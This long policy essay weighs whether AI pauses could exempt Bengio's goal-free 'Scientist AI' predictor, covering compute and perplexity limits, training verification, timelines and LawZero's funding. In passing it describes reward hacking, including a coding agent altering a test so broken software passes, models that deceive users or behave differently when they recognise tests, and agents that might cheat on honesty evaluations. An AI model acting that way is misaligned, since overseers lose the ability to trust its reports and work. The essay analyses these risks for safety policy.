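None of the best-known proposals for restricting AI contains an exception for scientist AI. Bengio came closest to proposing one when he described to 80,000 Hours the simplest treaty he could imagine. Countries that develop advanced AI would promise to do it safely, "maybe using techniques like Scientist AI" or any other method with strong assurances. Scientist AI would be one way to meet the treaty's safety standard, and an agent that met the same standard would also be allowed.

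Bengio had earlier co-written a proposal aimed only at agents. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, Science, 2024) would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning systems designed to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period. Cohen and colleagues want a ban because they think testing such an agent is unlikely to reveal its dangerous tendencies. A predictor falls outside their definition. But they would also tightly control the resources needed to build a banned agent, and a very capable predictor could be one of those resources.

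Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* for permitting tool AI in general. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A protein-structure model has only one of these properties and a powerful predictor has two, so both could stay legal, with more oversight for the predictor. Aguirre would also cap the computing power used to train or run a model, whatever its design.

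Other proposals restrict AI by its capability. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which Bengio signed, calls for a prohibition on AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. It would allow less capable agents but ban even a scientist AI, if superintelligent, until those conditions were met. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the statement in a March bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres.

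In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes further. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress when its sponsors announced it.

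Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so. The definition doesn't mention goals, and the summary lists no exception for systems without them. A predictor that forecast better than experts in most fields could therefore be illegal even if Bengio is right that it has no preferences. The bill's other test covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A predictor couldn't carry out such a plan by itself, but adding a fairly short program might enable it to.

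*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would restrict AI mainly by limiting computing power. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An international body could authorise exceptions in fields it considered safe, and the draft gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. Scientist AI would have difficulty qualifying for such an exception because it is meant to answer questions in every field.

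The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is about the speed of progress. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, Dean Ball, who signed the letter, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. A general speed limit like this wouldn't need a list of permitted systems, but it would slow scientist AI too unless someone exempted it.

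Bengio has made both narrower and broader demands than these. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports that in September he called for a ban on AI that develops more capable successors on its own. Such a ban would leave most agents legal and still let researchers consult a predictor. In November he called more broadly for a stop to developing ever more capable AI, and he told CBS News that the problem is most acute in the computing power used to train the next generation. He gave no figure for a limit and left open what regulation should look like. Read literally, the November demand could also stop the training of a full-scale scientist AI.

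### Four systems under one rule

Suppose a law restricts powerful AI but permits "AI without autonomous goals". Judges and inspectors would have to apply that phrase to real systems.

A protein-structure model takes a sequence of amino acids and predicts the protein's shape. It can do very little else, and it has no goals on any reasonable reading. Someone could still use it to help design a toxin, so the government would need a separate rule against misuse.

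A predictor that answers single questions should also be permitted, provided its makers are right that it has no goals. Inspectors can't establish that by reading its answers, so the law would need to rely on something they can check, such as whether training ever rewarded the predictor for anything that happened after it answered. The law would also have to permit the guardrail on the predictor's own answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing", because it decides whether to release each answer. A law against all automated decisions would therefore forbid one of the predictor's main safety features.

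Suppose someone puts the same predictor inside a loop of ordinary code that carries out its answers and feeds the results back to it. The whole system now pursues a goal over many steps, which makes it an agent. Inspectors who examined only the model would find nothing wrong, because the predictor and its training record haven't changed.

The system's owner could still argue that its goals aren't autonomous, since a person typed them in. If a court agreed, most of today's coding agents would be lawful for the same reason, and the law would restrict very little. The law therefore has to define "autonomous" by how the system acts, for example by whether it takes many steps towards a goal without a person deciding on each one.

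Bengio's predictor-based agent would also learn from fixed records instead of rewards, so a check on the training method might well clear it along with the predictor:

| System | Result if inspectors check only the training | Result if they check the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Lawful | Lawful |
| Predictor answering single questions | Lawful | Lawful |
| Same predictor in a loop of code | Lawful | Restricted |
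| Predictor-based agent | Probably lawful | Restricted |

Checking only the deployed system would also be a mistake. A company could train an ordinary model with rewards and let customers ask it single questions. The product would look like a predictor, but the model might have hidden goals that slanted its answers. The exception therefore needs one condition on how developers train the model and another on what people connect it to.

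The condition on use is difficult to write. The law could require a person to approve each action, but someone who clicks "approve" every ten seconds examines hardly any of them. A limit of 20 actions an hour would be harder to evade and would still allow slow work such as planning experiments.

Under these conditions, the predictor-based agent is illegal even if it is as safe as Bengio hopes. Legislators could allow it by permitting any agent whose maker demonstrates a low enough risk, as his treaty would. That would mean licensing systems on evidence of safety, and having no goals would be just one kind of evidence. Licensing makes more sense in the long run, but regulators would need a safety case to judge, and nobody has yet published one for the agent. Permitting only the predictor is more realistic for a pause that starts soon.

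### Limits on computing power

A rule that permits AI without goals may not matter if another rule limits computing power for training, because a predictor as capable as the best agents would need about as much computing power to train as they do.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the same formula holds for scientist AI, a predictor of that size would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ in the treaty draft by a factor of 120. Aguirre suggested a limit of 10²⁷ for training, and the predictor would use about an eighth of that. But his limit would also allow an ordinary model of the same size, which a company could turn into an agent.

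A limit on training compute low enough to stop the next generation of agents will also stop an equally large predictor. The main exception is small-scale research, such as LawZero's planned comparisons of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A training run with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which the treaty draft would permit under monitoring. LawZero could test its method during such a pause, but nobody could build the full system.

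Bengio and colleagues have a particular reason to object to limiting scientist AI's computing power. They argue that more computing power makes scientist AI both safer and more accurate, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the network closer to it. Current systems, they say, tend to become more prone to deception as computing power increases. If this is right, a limit that makes agents safer would make scientist AI less safe. But nobody has tested the claim on a scientist AI of any size, so regulators would have to grant the exemption before they had much evidence to support it.

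An exemption for scientist AI would also have to address what happens after training. Suppose a company uses it to train the predictor with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and turning the predictor into an agent by rewarding results takes another 2%, or 2.4 × 10²⁴. The company would have done 98% of the work legally. Uranium enrichment creates the same weakness in the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues would limit the later stage separately, to 10²³ operations, so the conversion would be illegal even if the initial training was exempt. A company could still make the predictor act as an agent by running it in a loop, which requires no further training.

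### Limits on how well a model predicts

A proposal from OpenAI could restrict scientist AI even more. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked rival developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would promise not to cross the limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

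The figures OpenAI published are for log-perplexity, which is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it)

for a text of n tokens. A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's models improved from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest ones. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the token that actually came next rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

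A limit on this score would mostly restrict the stage of training in which models learn to predict text. Scientist AI depends on this stage, and Bengio describes his method as closer to it than to the later stage, in which companies reward models for results. The later stage can make a model far better at reasoning without changing its score. Pachocki acknowledges this, and Mint's *Explained* quotes his warning that step-by-step reasoning brings a "drastic increase in capabilities" without reducing perplexity.

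In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite coming almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress between them came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The comparison is rough, partly because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. But a limit near GPT-4's score would apparently have allowed most of the progress that made agents useful, while stopping anyone from building a better predictor.

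The same article quotes an employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to computing power as a basis for limits because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on operations has to fall every time somebody finds a more efficient method, whereas a limit on perplexity would not.

The score is also an imperfect measure of what Bengio cares about. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model can predict a false rumour well without identifying it as false. Scientist AI is supposed to distinguish what people say from what is true, but doing so wouldn't improve its score.

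LawZero's best argument for permitting Scientist AI under Pachocki's proposal rests on the condition for crossing a limit. If developers may continue once they can understand and monitor their models, LawZero could argue that a predictor that states its explanations in ordinary language meets this condition earlier than an agent does. For the argument to succeed, other developers would have to agree to judge each design separately instead of waiting for a milestone that covers all designs.

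### Verifying what a model was trained to do

An exemption for predictors is only useful if inspectors can tell a predictor's training run from an agent's. Both use similar chips, similar networks and much of the same text, so inspectors who measured a data centre's electricity use could estimate how much training was going on but not what kind.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that many people think it is feasible to change the chips or the software so that rivals such as the United States and China could reliably check each other's training. He wants governments that hope to sign a treaty to encourage more research on this.

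Yonadav Shavit (2023) described how such a check could work in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run, including the code and the data. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the training and check whether they got the same snapshots. If the developer had used a different objective from the one in the record, the results wouldn't match. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested related methods in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, using language models that are small by today's standards.

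Inspectors would not have to repeat the whole run. Suppose they divide it into 10,000 segments and repeat 100 of them at random, which costs about 1% of the original training. If the developer secretly rewarded the model for results in 5% of the segments, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

If it did so in 1% of the segments, the chance of detection is 63%, and in 0.1% of them it is about 10%. Repeated sampling is good at detecting a developer who has trained an agent and called it a predictor, but much worse at finding a brief addition. Inspectors would also have to tolerate small mismatches, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

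Scientist AI should be easier to check than most systems. It trains on a fixed dataset with no feedback from the world, so the training record can contain everything inspectors need to repeat a segment of training. An agent that learned by browsing live websites would be harder to check because the websites change. Training must also ignore the consequences of the model's answers. Inspectors can mostly verify this without looking for goals inside the network, by checking that the code never gives the model information about what happened after an answer.

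Inspectors would still have to trust the argument that such training produces no goals. They would also need to check how the developer prepared the data, since this involves deciding which records count as facts and which as claims. Even a perfect inspection would cover only the model as it left training. To know that nobody trained it further, inspectors would have to track every copy and any chips powerful enough to train it. Shavit's scheme likewise depends on knowing who owns the chips, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden training elsewhere.

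Loops of ordinary code leave no trace in a training record and can run on a few chips, so inspectors would have to look for them in the questions that customers send. A treaty could require operators to keep exempt predictors in registered data centres and let inspectors read the logs of those questions. But customers would have to accept that inspectors might learn what they were asking about.

### Whether an exception would weaken the pause

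The most serious objection is that companies or governments would use the exception to prepare for building agents. Governments have used civilian nuclear technology in a similar way. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country that already had a legal predictor at full scale could break a treaty by building an agent much sooner than a country starting from scratch, because the training would be complete and writing the loop that turns the predictor into an agent might take days. Registered data centres, limits on later training and a cap on the rate of actions would make this harder while inspectors have access, but would help little after a government expelled the inspectors.

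Permitting scientist AI would also keep capability research going. If improvements to ordinary models carry over to scientist AI, as Bengio expects, the reverse should also be true. Suppose that during a three-year pause, engineers working on predictors make training four times as efficient. When the pause ends, companies could train an agent for a quarter of the former cost, and some of the time gained by the pause would be lost. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training for this reason.

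One reply is that regulators could exempt a particular design and freeze it, letting developers use the predictor and add data but not publish better training methods. This would protect the pause but slow the work needed to make scientist AI worth exempting. Another reply is that a pause is meant to give researchers time to make agents safe, and an honest predictor might help them do so. Whether this would compensate for the faster training depends on how much the predictor helps alignment research.

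Proponents of an exception can also argue that a stricter pause is useless if governments reject it. As an invented example, suppose the yearly risk of disaster is 10% with no pause and 2% under a pause without exceptions, which has a 50% chance of being adopted. The average risk is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. If an exception raises the chance of adoption to 70% and the risk under the pause to 3.5%, the average falls to 0.7 × 3.5% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.45%. If the exception instead raises the risk under the pause to 5%, the average is 6.5%, and the stricter proposal is better. With these numbers, the exception lowers the average risk only if the risk under the pause stays below about 4.3%.

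There is little evidence that exempting predictors would make restrictions on agents much more likely to be adopted. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. A government that opposes any slowdown is unlikely to change its mind because predictors would stay legal. The exemption is more likely to matter to governments already considering restrictions. Also in September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the largest AI companies to discuss how to support their efforts to slow down.

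Those governments would mainly want to know what they could do with a predictor during the pause. Negotiators have little to offer them until somebody trains one that is clearly more useful than existing models. Negotiators could still write the exception into a treaty in advance. The treaty would allow predictors above the computing limit only after inspectors had shown on smaller ones that they could verify the training.

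## Whether it can be ready in time

An exception for predictors is useful only if somebody builds a good one while the restrictions are in force. Scientist AI's other roles have deadlines too. Call R the date when the system is good enough for a role, and D the date after which it comes too late. The role can succeed only if R is before D, and both dates depend on the role:

| Role | What somebody has to build | What would make it too late |
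|---|---|---|
| Checking agents | A monitor, possibly a fine-tuned open model | Agents whose actions it cannot judge |
| Alignment research | A predictor that can judge untried training methods | Companies letting agents design the next models |
| Permitted exception | A predictor clearly more useful than existing models | The end of the pause |
| Replacing agents | A predictor, or an agent built from it, as large as the leading models | An economy that depends on ordinary agents |

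According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that monitors agents. A replacement for agents will take much longer, because it needs a full-scale training run that LawZero can't pay for.

The monitor's deadline is also the least strict, because a monitor that arrives after agents have done damage can still prevent later incidents. Some damage has already happened. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes this year's incidents as acts that would be crimes if a person committed them. Alignment research may have a firmer deadline. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if that system starts designing its successors before scientist AI is ready, scientist AI will be too late for the decision Bengio most wants it to inform.

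Nobody knows when any of these deadlines will fall. Suppose there is a constant chance h each year that a role's deadline passes. If the system takes T years to build, the chance that it arrives in time is

P(in time) = (1 − h)ᵀ

If h is 20%, a one-year project has an 80% chance of finishing in time and a five-year project has a 33% chance.

### LawZero's two kinds of experiment

Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April that LawZero's plans include training models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, using scientist AI's training objective and its way of presenting data. LawZero would compare each one with an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same data, so any clear difference in honesty or ability should come from the new method. These models would be too small to compete with commercial ones, and a small model may be honest partly because it isn't capable enough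 to deceive anyone. So a good result would justify a larger experiment but wouldn't show that the method works at full scale.

In the other kind, LawZero would continue training an existing model with the new objective and data. Bengio would prefer to start from a model that its developer has not yet trained with rewards. This approach would produce a more capable system at a much lower cost, but without the mathematical guarantee.

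LawZero would measure deception repeatedly as the fine-tuning continued. If a model deceived its users in 20% of test cases at the start, 12% after some fine-tuning and 6% after twice as much, more fine-tuning would look worthwhile. If the rate stayed at 12% instead, the remaining deception might come from the original training, which would be a reason to start from scratch. A falling rate could also mean that the model had learned to recognise the tests and behave differently in them, though this fine-tuning would give it less reason to do so than training that rewards good scores.

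LawZero has not published scores from either comparison. Its progress on the theory is easier to judge. In April, Bengio promised a paper with the mathematics, and LawZero released it on 2 July. He also said LawZero planned to release its contextualization pipeline soon. This software separates facts from claims. He thought engineers could build it fairly quickly because they would classify whole sources instead of individual statements. For example, they could mark the recorded outputs of computer programs as facts and everything in a newspaper archive as claims. The July paper still specified only what such a pipeline must do.

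The paper's list of future work also includes problems that adding engineers may not solve on schedule. Bengio and colleagues still have to test their assumptions about how the predictor learns the meaning of statements, find an efficient way to approximate the posterior, and make a safety case for agents built on the predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the programme would not take a decade because it is so close to current methods. That is plausible for a fine-tuned guardrail, but less plausible for a system with the full guarantee, which an unsolved research problem could delay for years.

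Even if the small models work, LawZero or someone else has to scale them up. Scaling from 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens to a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes 10,000 times as much computing power. Suppose the small models succeed in mid-2027, and each further stage takes six months and uses ten times as much computing power as the one before. The full-size model would then be ready in mid-2029. Increasing computing power a hundredfold at each stage would save a year, but a flaw that appeared only in big models would be much more expensive to find.

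### Anytime preparedness

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposed a short plan and a long plan that would run in parallel. The short plan fine-tunes existing models, and the long plan trains a scientist AI from scratch. The aim, which they called "anytime preparedness", is to have the best available safeguard ready whenever AI becomes dangerous, since nobody knows how soon that will happen.

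Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early system would be "scrappy" and probably wouldn't meet all the conditions of the proof, but that he would still use the theory to decide where to compromise. For example, he would keep the rule that training never gives the predictor any signal about the consequences of its answers, because it costs little, and save money on model size and engineering instead.

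The short plan is also meant to give the long one more time. Suppose building a guardrail delays the full system by six months but prevents enough accidents to postpone the deadline by a year. The programme gains six months. But companies might respond to the guardrail by releasing more capable agents sooner. If that brought the deadline forward by nine months, the programme would lose three months overall.

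Wiblin gave an argument for quick fixes that he thinks persuades most people in technical AI safety. If quick fixes can reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they achieve four times as much as a perfect method that later removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that researchers should try both, especially as his approach would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. The comparison also assumes that the quick fixes keep working. If more capable agents learn to evade them and the risk returns to 50%, the perfect method will remove five times as much risk as in Wiblin's example.

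### The turn to shorter-term goals

In January, Bengio was increasingly confident that he could build a safe system in a reasonable time, according to Infobae's report on his interview with Fortune (*Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*, 2026). In April, he told 80,000 Hours that LawZero needed to speed up its work over "the coming year or two".

By November, he expected trouble sooner because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and then the attack on Hugging Face, he told CBS News. LawZero had therefore turned its research towards goals that might make a difference sooner. It now wants to show that a different way of training AI can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats at its task and tries to hide it.

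Bengio compared today's training to rewarding drivers for arriving sooner and then putting speed detectors on the highway. The drivers learn to slow down only near the detectors, and clever ones might tamper with them. He wants something more like a driver who believes God sees everything and so behaves well everywhere. This comparison fits an agent with a built-in guardrail better than it fits the predictor, because the religious driver may still want to speed, whereas the predictor is supposed to have no such wish.

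It is hard to tell how much work LawZero has moved away from the long plan. LawZero describes its research as a "multi-step pathway to safe advanced AI" but gives no dates for the steps. In April, its first planned product was already a guardrail, so the change may be mostly in emphasis.

The change makes sense if the danger is closer. If the yearly chance of missing the deadline rises from 10% to 30%, a one-year project's chance of arriving in time falls from 90% to 70%, while a five-year project's falls from 59% to 17%. To be the better choice, the long project must then be worth more than four times as much as the short one if it arrives in time, up from about one and a half times as much.

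If LawZero puts nearly all its staff on fine-tuning, though, it could end up with a decent monitor but no progress on the five-year project to build the system meant to make monitors trustworthy.

### How fast agents are improving

The most widely used measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos that METR evaluated in March 2026.

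*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and every six or seven months since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months. This estimate used METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five.

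Horizons that double every d months grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) over m months. If LawZero needs two years, agents' horizons would grow about 11-fold with a doubling time of seven months, 64-fold with four months, and nearly 300-fold with METR's 89 days. A system designed to check today's agents could therefore have to check very different ones by the time it is ready.

The same rates give rough dates, starting from 16 hours in March 2026. If horizons double every four months, agents would reach tasks that take a person a month of full-time work in spring 2027, and a year of work in summer 2028. If horizons double every seven months, those dates would be early 2028 and spring 2030.

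These dates are extrapolations, and the measurements behind them are becoming less reliable. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot say how far the best models have passed that point. A 50% success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. The horizon measures ability, not danger, so an agent that can work for a month may be harmless if it has few permissions, while a swarm of agents with shorter horizons can break into a company.

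One advantage of a fine-tuned guardrail is that it can start from the newest open model. Suppose open models trail the best agents by eight months, and LawZero needs four more months to fine-tune and test one. If horizons double every four months, the guardrail's underlying model will have a horizon an eighth as long as the best agent's. The ratio stays at about an eighth if LawZero repeats the process for each new open model, but falls to one in 64 if it keeps the same guardrail for another year. A guardrail can often judge work it couldn't do, so it can still be useful with a shorter horizon, but it will soon fall too far behind if nobody updates it.

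Forecasters disagree widely about where these trends lead. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If that rate continues, only a few years remain for the long plan. The Forecasting Research Institute found much later dates when it surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives this century.

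The forecasts differ partly because the institute's panel had to forecast when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An agent could cause a disaster long before it reached that level. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So the later forecasts are a reason to keep the long plan going, but they don't show that a monitor can be delayed.

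### What could change the race

A pause would help most if it slowed agents without slowing scientist AI. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold over LawZero's two-year programme. If all developers stopped improving their agents for six of those months, horizons would grow about 23-fold. The pauses so far have been much shorter, and each affected only one company. OpenAI paused for 11 days in September, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks. At the same rate, horizons grow about 6% in 11 days and about 27% in six weeks.

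If the pause limited computing power, LawZero could still run its small experiments, but nobody could build the full-size predictor. Such a pause would therefore help more in 2027 than after LawZero was ready to scale up.

The method could be ready sooner if a large developer copied it. Such a developer already has the chips, raw data and engineers, and could keep most of its current training methods. In the earlier example, a developer that covered the 10,000-fold increase in two stages instead of four would finish in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029. LawZero's new focus on reward hacking could make large developers more likely to copy the method, because their customers also dislike agents that cheat, such as a coding agent that delivers broken software after altering a test to make it pass.

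The developer would first have to notice the results. Wiblin worried that companies were working so frantically that they might ignore even very good experiments, and Bengio agreed that they might. A company could also copy only the convenient parts of the method. If it trained a model on contextualized data and then rewarded it for completing customers' tasks, it might get a more honest agent, but it would violate the conditions of the proof.

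AI agents could also do some of LawZero's research. They have done well on alignment problems where each attempt is short and produces a score, and LawZero's small-model comparisons could be set up that way. In an experiment on training a strong model with help from a weaker one, Anthropic chose models of 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters partly because small models make experiments fast. LawZero plans to use models of similar size. Wiblin suggested that existing language models could also prepare the training data by labelling who said what, when and where.

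If half of a two-year programme consists of writing code and running small experiments, and agents make that half three times as fast, the programme takes 16 months. Horizons would grow 16-fold in that time if they still doubled every four months, compared with 64-fold over the full two years. But other developers have the same agents, or better ones, and AI help could also shorten the doubling time. If it fell to three months, horizons would grow 40-fold during the programme. Below about 2.7 months, they would grow more than 64-fold, and LawZero would be further behind than if nobody had used agents for research.

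Relying on agents would also conflict with Bengio's request that companies not let untrusted AI design its successors. An agent that cheated on LawZero's honesty tests could make a bad method look good, and one that mislabelled claims as facts could mislead the predictor. LawZero could limit these risks by using agents to search for promising methods on small models, then having people rewrite the code and check samples of the data before any large training run. This extra work would use up some of the months the agents had saved.

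## Whether governments and donors can pay for it

LawZero has enough money to test scientist AI on small models, but far too little to build one as large as the leading commercial models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions of dollars. He plans to spend the early money on a demonstration good enough to persuade others to pay for the rest.

LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World. Be Giant reports $40 million, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. By April 2026 donors had given about $35 million, and Bengio was "pretty confident" of reaching hundreds of millions soon with help from governments. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAN$300 million (somewhat over US$200 million). That could bring its total to about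 $250 million, seven times the April figure.

Tom's Hardware reported this year that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, over 20,000 times the $35 million LawZero had raised by April. With the new government money, the ratio is nearly 3,000 to one. LawZero doesn't need to match this spending, because much of it pays for data centres that serve customers, and one data centre can train many models. The cost of a single model is a better comparison.

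### What a full-scale model costs

A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it needs

1.2 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 83 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $170 million. The same assumptions give the cost of LawZero's cheaper options:

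| Project | Operations | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| Train a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²² | $17,000 |
| Fine-tune a trillion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million |
| Train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $170 million |

Each of these figures covers one successful run. A developer also pays for earlier experiments, failed runs, and staff. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, the research group Epoch AI (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly for research, and that only a minority of the research computing went to the final training runs of released models.

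Staff are expensive too. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Energy accounted for 2% to 6%, and most of the rest went on chips, servers and networking. The paper also found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Those models are now old, and developers publish little about what newer ones cost.

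Failed runs could cost more for scientist AI than for an ordinary model, because nobody has tried the method at scale. If each full-size attempt had an even chance of failing, LawZero would need two attempts on average, or about $340 million in chip rental. The method might also need more computation for each token, since the system has to propose and score explanations as it trains. In Wiblin's summary, Bengio thinks the new design need not cost more, but if it took five times as many operations, one full-size run would cost over $800 million. Bengio's estimate of "billions" is reasonable once experiments and staff are included.

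Preparing the data should be cheap by comparison. A language model uses about two operations per parameter to read a token, so a 10-billion-parameter model could read and label all 20 trillion tokens with 4 × 10²³ operations, or 0.3% of the operations in the full training run. Rewriting the text would cost more, but probably only a few million dollars.

Fine-tuning an existing model saves the most money, because someone else has already paid for the large training run. LawZero can also reuse published network designs, training software and raw data. It still has to pay for its own experiments and staff, and for a full training run if it wants the guarantee.

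### Donors

Philanthropy has paid for LawZero's theoretical work and its first staff. LawZero's supporters include the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. By January, Fortune (2026) also listed the Gates Foundation as a backer.

OpenAI's history suggests that donations can fall far short of what advanced AI costs. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, but by its own account it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm because it expected to need billions for computing. LawZero would face the same problem with a full-scale model. If the model cost $2 billion, that would be more than a fifth of what the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest, spends in a year on all its causes.

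Donations to AI safety could grow, since many people who worry about AI have become rich through Anthropic's share sale. But much of their wealth is in shares of Anthropic, which sells agents, and they might prefer to fund work that makes those agents safer.

LawZero chose to be a non-profit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. If Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have supplied more than four fifths of its money. LawZero would find it hard to continue at its new size if they withdrew, though that doesn't mean they will interfere with the research.

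### Canada and Germany

Canada backed LawZero in principle before naming a sum. The Logic reported that LawZero couldn't yet say how much it wanted from the federal government. When Canada launched its AI strategy in June, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised LawZero's plan to oversee agents. In July, LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he was seeking federal money partly for staff and computing.

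Canada's partnership with Germany developed over the same period. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) announced a digital alliance in December, whose first task was a joint declaration on AI. The declaration followed in February and named LawZero's research as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The two countries announced the funding seven months later. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at CAN$150 million and Germany's at €100 million (a little over CAN$160 million).

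The words "up to" set a maximum. The September announcement gives no payment schedule and doesn't say what LawZero must achieve to receive the money. There is no sign of a larger grant since then.

Canada alone is unlikely to pay for a full-scale model. Its share is smaller than the CAN$240 million it promised in 2024 to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. A $2 billion model would cost close to CAN$3 billion, more than the CAN$2 billion Canada set aside that year for its national AI computing strategy.

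LawZero could also spend the new CAN$300 million quickly. It had about 40 staff in July, and Ramadori told Patriquin he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 later. At an assumed CAN$250,000 per person per year, including overheads, 100 people would cost CAN$100 million over four years, leaving CAN$200 million for computing. A staff of 300 would use up all the money in that time.

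### A larger coalition

More countries could share the cost. Wiblin suggested that Canada, the UK, the EU and Australia would struggle to beat the leading companies using the same methods, but might have a chance with a different one that is safer and perhaps more capable. Bengio agreed, and added that a safe method would give them something to bargain with. He cited a warning by Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, that middle powers must work together or be "on the menu".

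Canada, Germany, the UK and Australia could easily afford a $5 billion programme, which would cost about 0.04% of their combined annual economic output. The difficulty is getting each of them to contribute. Bengio calls AI safety a global public good, meaning that a country benefits whether or not it pays.

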